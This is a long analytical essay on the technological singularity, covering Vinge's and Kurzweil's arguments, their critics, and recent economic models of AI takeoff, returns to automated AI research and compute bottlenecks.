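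Vinge argued that a mind that stays at the same capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely, it must keep growing, but once it has grown enough, it will have little fellow-feeling with the self it started from. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with the journalist Kevin Kelly for *Wired*, Vinge said that a creature a million times greater than you would resemble you about as much as you resemble the zygote you came from. Kelly thought this sounded like birth. Vinge agreed, but added that "it's the end of Kevin Kelly". He compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye, so dark it looks black, that has to spread through a bathtub and then further each time the mind expands.

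Vinge must have meant by the tape loop that a person's interests and habits of thought would run out, because no brain would run out of possible states in a few thousand years. A finite memory must eventually repeat a state, but a memory of only 300 bits already has about 2 × 10^90 of them, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. It is possible that interests would run out, but this is a guess about psychology, and people who forget things can enjoy them again. It is also uncertain whether a mind that grew enough would stop being the same person. An eighty-year-old has little in common with the infant she once was, and nobody says that the infant died. Vinge could answer that the growth he describes is vastly greater, but he does not say how much growth would end the original person.

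The growth problem is too slow to count as a break within about one lifetime. The break would be people no longer dying of old age, and the gradual loss of their original selves would be a consequence thousands of years later.

Copying and merging would change things much sooner. Vinge expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate at many speeds, some far faster than speech or writing. He asked what happens "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self can grow or shrink to suit a problem. These possibilities bear on what Arendt called plurality, the fact that no two people are the same, because a copied person would share an entire past with someone else, and merging two people would produce one person with both their pasts.

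Ordinary moral rules would then become hard to apply. If a woman borrows money and is then copied twice, it is unclear whether each of the three owes the full sum, each owes a third, or only one owes anything. If a murderer merges with an innocent man, a court cannot punish one without the other. Vinge concluded that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on the idea of isolated, unchanging minds with narrow links between them.

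He still expected some ethics to survive. He suggested that people might distinguish self from others by how much information passes between them. He also saw promise in a "Meta-Golden Rule" that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He attributed it to Good but could no longer find the source. I think his conclusion about good and evil is too strong on his own terms, because others have a reason not to torture a being that can suffer, whether or not it can merge with them. The rules that would need replacing are those that depend on counting persons and tracking them through time, such as rules about debts, votes and punishment.

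Superintelligence would also not necessarily bring about these changes. Vinge simply states that the world after the singularity will involve extremely fast links between minds. Software is easy to copy, so a machine mind could presumably be copied too. To copy a human mind, someone would have to read out a living brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, or find some other method. A superintelligence might manage this, but that is a further assumption. People who chose to remain unaltered would keep their separate selves, although they would have to live alongside beings who did not. Vinge did not estimate how many people would take part, so he left open whether such a change would reach most of humanity.

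Vinge kept the word "singularity" partly because of his doubts about personal identity. Some participants in the 1998 discussion preferred "horizon", since a horizon recedes as one approaches it, and people whose minds grew along the way might never notice a break. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience the change that way. But "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives at the other end, and he doubted that identity would persist through so large a change.

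### Two claims in the "opaque wall"

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". The image combines a claim about knowledge, that nobody can predict what will follow the singularity, with a claim about the world, that life will be radically different. Either could be true without the other. Nobody can predict next year's lottery numbers, but they will not transform human life. Astronomers can predict a radical change, since they expect the brightening sun to eventually make the earth uninhabitable.

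Vinge made both stronger and weaker claims about how little we can know of what follows the singularity. A biographical page from Elon University quotes him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In his 1998 replies, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. By 2007 he was again comparing our view of later events to a flatworm's view of opera.

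Chess is a counterexample to the strong version. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that the developers of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would choose at each turn. They could predict that it would try to win, and it did. Similarly, someone who plays a much stronger opponent cannot predict the opponent's moves but can predict losing, and that prediction becomes safer as the opponent's advantage grows.

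Yampolskiy also offers a proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them accurately could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The argument rules out only a person who could predict every decision. A beginner, for example, can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts this limit, since he denies only precise and consistent prediction and allows that people may do better than chance.

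Finney made a similar point about Vinge's comparisons with animals. Insects understand nothing about people, yet a butterfly flees from a large approaching body, and lice and cockroaches have done well among people for thousands of years. In his post of 7 September 1998 he inferred that people might predict the posthuman behaviour that matters to them without understanding the rest. Hanson went further and argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. People can, so even if a superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish, it might be able to explain to us much of what it was doing.

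Bostrom, who also took part, thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. In *Singularity and Predictability*, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, he predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents competed, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour. Above all, he argued, people would create the superintelligence and could influence its values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit those values. Predicting the outcome might therefore only require knowing what its makers will value.

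This is a good answer to "completely unknowable", but it helps least with predicting human life. An expanding sphere of colonised space might contain billions of flourishing people or none. The prediction from values assumes that the makers can give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could make the prediction fail. The comparison with chess has the same limitation. Deep Blue's opponents knew its goal because the rules of chess define winning. Someone who knows that a superintelligence will achieve its goals, but not what they are, cannot say whether people will still grow old or have to work.

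### Is ignorance evidence of a break?

If nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, then nobody can know that it will be radically different. Vinge could not consistently hold both that the future after the singularity is completely unknowable and that the singularity will end the human era. Ignorance counts equally against confidence that life will go on much as before and confidence that it will not.

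The reason we couldn't predict the future may still be evidence that the human condition would change. In the interview excerpted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that the future would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us". If that happened, people would no longer come up with most new ideas, as they have throughout history, and this would be a large change whether or not anyone could predict its effects. But this support for a break comes from the premise about who does the inventing, and the opaque wall adds nothing to it.

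Novelists' difficulty is weaker evidence still, because a story needs characters readers can understand. Damien Sullivan, a participant in the 1998 discussion, imagined human beings dissolving into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist observed only a modest rise in national product. Such a world would be hard for a novelist to write about, despite its ordinary economic growth.

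### The symptoms, and a future without a singularity

Vinge named signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs until only a small elite did truly productive work, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would come true. His examples in 1993 were programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design. AI systems now also write software and do part of the research that produces their successors, so automation has spread to higher-level work, as he expected. Mass unemployment has not followed, and most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs.

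He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He had no measurements, and joked that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Ideas probably travel faster now, but the internet would explain that even if superhuman minds were not on the way.

His hardware test is more useful because the result could have counted against his prediction. If no singularity was coming, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly around 2005, but mainly because of heat, and the number of transistors on the best chips kept growing for many years.

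In 2007 Vinge described a later form of this failure, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". In it, programmers never learn to exploit more powerful machines, large automation projects collapse, and customers lose interest in faster hardware, so manufacturers stop improving it even though no physical limit prevents them. By 2026 the opposite had happened, with AI driving much of the demand for faster chips. This removes one reason to expect that no singularity will occur, but it does not show that superhuman minds are near, and it has no bearing on whether human selves could ever be copied or merged.

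Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he sketched three futures without it. In the first, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns. The second is a long golden age in which population declines peacefully and everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living. The third, which he thought more plausible than the golden age, is a cycle of disasters and recoveries. To improve the odds, he recommended research into extending human life, so that people could expect to be alive in 500 years, and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth.

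Both proposals would change circumstances on Arendt's list, the first by removing the natural limit on a life and the second by ending human dependence on the earth. Vinge made them for futures in which superhuman intelligence never appears. He also thought it reasonable that the species would become "something greater" without a singularity, perhaps 20,000 or 50,000 years from now, but that change would be too gradual to be a break within anyone's lifetime.

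## How did Ray Kurzweil change the idea?

Good and Vinge thought that one event, the arrival of a mind more intelligent than any human being, would set off all the other changes. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for early machines that read printed text and recognised speech, based his case for the singularity on a trend instead. He argued that technology had always improved exponentially and that this would lead people to merge with their machines around 2045. His argument gave the idea a date. It also described what would happen to human beings, which Good's had not.

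### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) defends it at length, arguing that evolution uses the methods produced by one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner. Cells took billions of years to develop, while *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Technology continues the process, because people use each generation of tools to make better ones. Success also attracts money, which increases the growth rate itself.

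Any single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. When its progress stalls, another method replaces it. His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines belonged to five paradigms, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, described only the fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

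He also gave a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. So dW/dt = cW for some constant c, and W grows exponentially. This is the growth equation from the discussion of Good with r = 1. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises too, and W follows a double exponential. Neither curve reaches infinity in finite time. The model also has no term for problems getting harder, which is the basis of Thorstad's main objection to Good.

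Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

By this formula, a dollar should have bought about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports an increase of about 11,200 times since the 2005 book appeared. That is a doubling roughly every sixteen months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. Exponential growth has continued for a remarkably long time, but its rate has not kept rising as he predicted.

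### Twenty thousand years in a century

The best-known claim in the 2001 essay is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the year-2000 rate. Kurzweil assumed that the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate at its end gives 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years, for a total of 20,460. Counting each decade at the rate at its start gives 10,230, and a rate that rises smoothly gives about 14,800. His figure therefore depends on the most generous way of counting, and half of it comes from the 2090s.

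The doubling time matters much more. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the smooth count would give about 900 years. Kurzweil measured the rate by how quickly paradigm shifts follow each other, so the doubling time depends on what counts as a paradigm shift. Computing power is easier to measure, but a thousand times as much of it does not obviously produce a thousand times as much progress.

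In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil also wrote that the next "20 years" of progress after 2000 would take only fourteen years, and the same amount again only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that this quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. If every period lasted half as long as the one before, the periods would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But this does not happen if the rate of progress rises smoothly, doubling every decade. The periods then last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit.

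### What happens in 2045?

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) places the trend in a six-epoch history of the universe. The first four epochs are physics and chemistry, life and its DNA, brains, and technology. In the fifth, which begins with the singularity, human technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe until the universe "wakes up".

Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near* defines the singularity as a future period in which technology advances so fast and affects people so deeply that it permanently changes human life. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* rightly calls this vaguer than earlier definitions, which referred to the arrival of superintelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers keeps the older sense, using the word for an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's definition, like Erden's later one, assumes the change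 in human life instead of arguing for it.

Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it could not tell it from a person. He put the singularity later, in 2045, for reasons that AI Impacts reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. According to that reconstruction, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world would then spend a billion times as much, a trillion dollars a year, and so add 10^26 calculations per second each year, which he took to be the capacity of all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10^26, so each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil thought that only this later stage would transform human abilities profoundly enough to count as the singularity. AI Impacts objects that it is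 unclear why a profound disruption would require a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity marks a level he chose, since an exponential curve has no special point of its own. If a quantity grows as e^(kt), moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by e^(ks), which is the same as changing the vertical scale. The "knee" where the curve seems to shoot upwards therefore depends on the scale. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2006) drew the same exponential on four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge, concluded in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, that people on such a curve will always think a singularity is just ahead.

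Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity "is not a discrete event", but he argued that the same growth can have very different effects at different levels. For example, only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, but its growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world.

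This is a good reply to Kelly, because steady growth can still have a sudden effect when it crosses a threshold. But Kurzweil then has to show where the threshold is, and he cannot work that out from the computing trend. The date also depends on how fast the trend moves. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, which Kurzweil fitted into little more than a decade by assuming that doubling times would keep shrinking. At one doubling every sixteen months, they would take forty years, which would move his original threshold to the 2070s.

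### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil supported the law with charts of major events since the early universe, which show the gaps between events shrinking towards the present. The biologist PZ Myers accused him of choosing events that fitted the pattern. Kurzweil defended the charts by saying that he had also plotted lists from fifteen other sources and that they showed the same acceleration.

Modis, who had collected most of those lists, argues that the fifteen sources were not independent, though he does not accuse Kurzweil of picking events to fit. One list had reached Modis without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists strongly influenced both. A further list came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil also counted the average of thirteen of the lists as an additional source. So the lists give much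 weaker support than fifteen independent sources would.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) also suggests that the pattern could arise even if everyone chose events honestly. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list of important events will be crowded towards the present. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. This seems to me the most serious objection to the milestone charts. Using independent lists does not remove the bias if everyone who writes one lives in roughly the same century.

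The milestones would not support Kurzweil's date of 2045 even if they were reliable. Modis fitted an exponential to the change that each milestone brought, and in his fit the gaps between milestones shrank by about half each time. Such gaps add up to a finite period, so the fit implied hyperbolic growth in calendar time, with change becoming infinite by about 2023. Kurzweil had told Kelly that extending the line on a chart of this kind was invalid, and that the chart's only point was that paradigm shifts had accelerated in the past.

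Modis instead proposed an S-curve for the milestones, with the next one due around 2033. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none appeared. This is some evidence against the exponential, although anyone who counts deep learning as a cosmic milestone will disagree.

Modis also argues that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts this for individual paradigms and even for computing as a whole, but he expects no final ceiling in this century. Modis places the ceiling much closer. From the histories of world population, American oil production and Moore's law, he infers that a process has already reached several per cent of its ceiling by the time its growth looks explosive, so less than a hundredfold increase would then remain. But to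 make this argument, he has to locate a knee on each curve, the point where growth starts to look explosive, and he had just shown that this point depends on the observer. Three examples also cannot show that computing's ceiling is near, even if it must have one.

### Kurzweil's record

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made in 1999 for the year 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, a success rate of 86 per cent. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked independent volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions, and they rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. In a later assessment of the predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half as plainly false.

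Many predictions were vague enough for a sympathetic grader to pass and a strict one to fail, which probably explains much of the gap. Others were clear, such as Kurzweil's predictions that by 2019 life expectancy would exceed one hundred years and computers would mostly project images directly onto the retina. Life expectancy in the United States that year was about 79. He did better on hardware. He expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's capacity, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by 2010, and they did so two or three years later.

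Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks much better now than it once did. He bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported objections from neuroscientists and AI researchers that nobody had the faintest idea how to do it. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, though the bet requires much longer interviews. Kurzweil's forecast also went beyond the test. He told Science Friday that he expected a computer that could do basically anything a human can.

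He was less accurate about how this would happen. In 2006 he thought researchers would work out the principles behind several hundred regions of the brain within about twenty years, and that computers would then use those principles. Neuroscientists have not worked them out, and engineers built today's language models without them. His critics were right that the brain is hard to understand, but they wrongly assumed that machines could not imitate human conversation until somebody understood the brain.

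Modis's forecasts have been no more accurate than many of Kurzweil's. In 2012 he argued that the internet rush had ended, and expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent within ten years and grow further only later. More than two-thirds of the world's people now use the internet. He also expected transistors per chip to increase less than eightfold, but the number on the largest graphics processors rose about fifteenfold between 2012 and 2024.

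### The merger

*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps the law, now stated for information technologies, and the dates 2029 and 2045. It describes the growth of computing as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means simple exponential growth. Kurzweil stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor and that no rate of change will become infinite. He also defines the event as people connecting their brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud" and gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them.

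Kurzweil had already described the merger in the 2001 essay. He expected robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with neurons by 2030. No such robots exist today, although electrode implants let a small number of paralysed people control computers. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, criticises the 2024 book for neglecting the ethical, social and existential problems that such changes would bring.

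Kurzweil answered the fear that machines will replace humanity by predicting that people will become part machine. He argued that the new intelligence will derive from human biology and culture, so "our civilization will remain human". He thought that superhuman minds would willingly serve people who declined to enhance themselves, and that this would take only a trivial part of those minds' capacity. But having ample capacity to serve people does not show that the minds would want to.

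### Would the same people survive?

Merging with machines would let people outlive their bodies only if they remained the same people afterward. In 2001 Kurzweil found it hard to decide whether they would. He reasoned that because the particles in his body are constantly replaced, he must be a pattern, like the shape water makes as it flows around rocks. Copying that pattern into a computer would then seem to preserve him. But if someone scanned him in his sleep and offered to dispose of his old brain, he would object that he was still there.

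He then imagined surgeons replacing his neurons a few at a time with artificial ones that work the same way. His friends would notice nothing, and he would feel like the same man after every operation. Yet the result would be the same as if someone had copied him and destroyed the original, a conflict he noticed but did not resolve.

Chalmers developed the case for survival in his 2010 article. Suppose each month a circuit with exactly the same function replaces one per cent of a man's brain. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month. If he survives every month, he is still there after a hundred months, when none of his biological brain is left. Chalmers considered gradual replacement the safest form of uploading and was reasonably confident that a person would survive it. He was much less sure that a person would survive a scan that destroys the brain at once.

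The argument resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but after enough removals no heap is left. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and each operation removes a little of it. The comparison is imperfect because the sand disappears while the man's memories and abilities remain. I think Chalmers's argument makes survival plausible, provided that the circuits support consciousness as well as behaviour. It also shows why Kurzweil was wrong to equate gradual replacement with copying a person and killing the original, since two processes can produce the same arrangement of parts even if the person survives only one of them.

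The philosopher Susan Schneider argues against merging with AI in *Artificial You* (2019). She objects that if a person is a pattern, two copies with the same pattern would both be that person, although they are two different people. A defender could add that the pattern must also continue along a single path through space and time, but then an upload sent to a distant computer would not be the same person. She also points out that an enhancement changes the pattern, so someone who believes that people are patterns needs to know how much change a person can survive, and Kurzweil does not say. Schneider concludes that a person who hopes to merge with AI may instead be replaced by someone else, and she recommends caution because nobody knows whether the person would survive.

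Chalmers's argument does not answer this last objection, because his replacement circuits do only what the old neurons did. Kurzweil's merger would add a million times more computing power, so the original brain would contribute about a ten-thousandth of one per cent of the total. This raises Vinge's worry about a self that grows until little of the original remains. A person would probably survive a modest memory implant, just as people survive learning a language, but that does not show that they would survive a millionfold expansion, especially one completed within a few years.

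Humanity could still continue in a weaker sense. People accept that humanity has survived even though everyone born before 1900 has died, because later generations inherited their languages and ways of life. Enhanced minds might inherit these things too. Kurzweil's claim that civilization will remain human could therefore be true even if Schneider is right and nobody survives the merger, but merging would then not save a person who did it to avoid dying.

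## How did researchers turn the singularity into a measurable claim, and what do the measurements show?

Good argued from the logic of self-improvement, Vinge from the limits of foresight, and Kurzweil from the history of computing. But many people treated the three arguments as one prediction called the singularity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) objected and sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

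| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so people should expect more change than their own past suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about the world after that |
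| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds smarter than ours could improve intelligence further, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone might extend Moore's law to 2099 to predict how much computing a dollar will buy that year, with machines overtaking people before then. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can make such a prediction. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is true, the prediction is far too low, because machines thinking at the speed of chips would by then be designing the new chips. If computing power stayed on a smooth curve long after machines took over its design, that would be evidence for Kurzweil's view and against Good's.

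Two years later, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. One of them places the singularity at the moment when progress starts to slow down. He also reviewed the mathematical models and found that many explode when an exponent is above 1, as the growth equation in the discussion of Good does. Some economists had ruled out such exponents because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg answered that a model can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near the point where it gives an infinite result.

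Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. In it, AI systems enlarge the community of computer scientists, and a community twice as large doubles computing power per dollar twice as fast. If the doubling time is initially four years, computing power per dollar becomes infinite between four and five years after machines reach roughly human ability. Cutting spending on AI a hundredfold delays this only to about year 21. Spending matters so little because the model has no term for problems getting harder.

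Sandberg also doubted that long historical series, such as world population or lists of milestones, could support or refute an intelligence explosion. The claim is about what happens once machines do the inventing, but these series record what human inventors achieved, so testing it requires measuring AI research.

### From "singularity" to "takeoff"

In the following years, researchers increasingly wrote about "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The term made it easier to discuss the speed of the change separately from its cause. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky has come to think that human engineers might produce a sudden jump before machines improve themselves at all.

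In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He looked for evidence in human evolution, where natural selection kept adding brainpower, but recognised that this evidence might be biased. Creatures that can ask the question must descend from a line in which extra brainpower was an advantage, so their history may suggest higher returns than are typical. He presented the question as an open problem.

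Bostrom set out his ratio of design effort to difficulty in *Superintelligence* (2014), naming the two quantities optimisation power and recalcitrance. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted days or less. The ratio is a good way to organise the argument, but neither quantity has a unit, so nobody could measure either one.

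In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled AI takeoff using quantities that people can at least estimate. His model tracks the computing power used to train AI (usually called compute), spending on chips, software efficiency, and the share of tasks that AI can do. Takeoff begins when AI could do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks and ends when it could do all of them. He also considered what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed and only software improved. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he called hyperbolic growth under those conditions a "software-only singularity".

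*Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, extends this division by distinguishing three feedback loops. AI can improve its own software, the design of chips, or the factories that produce them. The software loop will probably be the first to run without people, and it has the shortest delays, since developers only have to train a new model. Chip production will probably be last, because someone has to build the factories. An explosion might need only the software loop, or software and chip design together, or all three. Even if software alone cannot sustain an explosion, a slower one might therefore still happen, and it would give people more warning.

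### How to estimate the returns to AI research

Most recent work on the software loop borrows an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, often measured by how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

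If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. The equation becomes dA/dt = c · A^(1 + λ − β) for some constant c, and progress keeps speeding up if λ is greater than β. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. This ratio differs from the exponent in Good's growth equation, but the two exceed 1 in exactly the same cases.

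Researchers can estimate the ratio, r, from historical data. When software improves at a steady percentage rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

The best-known recent estimates appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). The paper has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It takes its figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. Their 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress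 would fade.

To show what these estimates would mean, Chan and colleagues average them to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, as doublings do now, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The result is sensitive to r. With β set to 1, the same arithmetic gives about thirty-one months for r = 1.2 and about nine months for r = 1.9. In the original calculation, the formula reaches infinity in the nineteenth month, so the tenfold speed-up two months earlier is close to the point where the formula must fail. But the calculation leaves out any jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (small units of text) a day, while a model produces around 500,000 on a research task lasting up to eight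 hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, give or take about a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of human researchers AI companies employ.

There are good reasons to distrust the estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which may miss people in neighbouring fields who also drove progress. Companies were also buying far more compute in the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from better or more plentiful chips. The average λ of 1.40 suggests this, because it implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though one would expect them to get in each other's way. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which creates an error in the opposite direction. An earlier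 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) reached a similar position, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises as suggestive but not conclusive.

It is also unclear what A should measure, since software can improve either by doing the same work with less compute or by doing work that no earlier system could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives each kind of improvement its own parameter. Greater efficiency lets each chip do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats the tasks as complements, so doing more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Under that assumption, even unlimited copies of an AI system cannot push research past the limit set by the remaining human tasks. Capability has to improve as well, and the existing estimates of r do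 not show how fast that would happen.

### Could a shortage of compute stop the loop?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as thought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. Twenty million automated researchers would have to share those chips.

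Whether this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, researchers who lack chips can compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully. If it is zero, they need labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and the loop could run on software alone. In their second model, which accounts for experiments at the scale of the largest training runs needing more compute every year, σ is near zero. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have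 to grow with the largest models.

Better algorithms do not obviously solve this problem. They reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but they also let the same chips do the equivalent of a larger training run. If an experiment has to be, say, a hundredth the size of the largest run, it grows by the same factor and the saving disappears.

One way around this limit would be to learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and that automated researchers might become better at it. However, some of the most important improvements show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers have a lot of compute and fairly small ones when they have little. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately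 extreme formula in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A also reaches 100. After that, they don't help unless training compute increases too.

AI companies could settle much of this dispute by randomly giving some research teams more people and others more compute, then comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment and a cheaper survey asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone publishes such data, confidence on either side seems premature. Another uncertainty is how far developers could avoid long training runs, which can take three months or more, by repeatedly improving an existing model.

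### How close are current systems to the threshold?

Estimates of r apply to a future in which machines do all the research. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is already strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. (METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and two of the paper's nine authors work there.) The paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require complete automation or faster-than-exponential growth.

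Their test multiplies three numbers:

- The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors set it at 1.
- The response of capabilities to efficiency is about 6.5. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 6.5 points.
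- The response of research to capabilities is the gain in research effort from one more point on the index. There is hardly any direct evidence about it.

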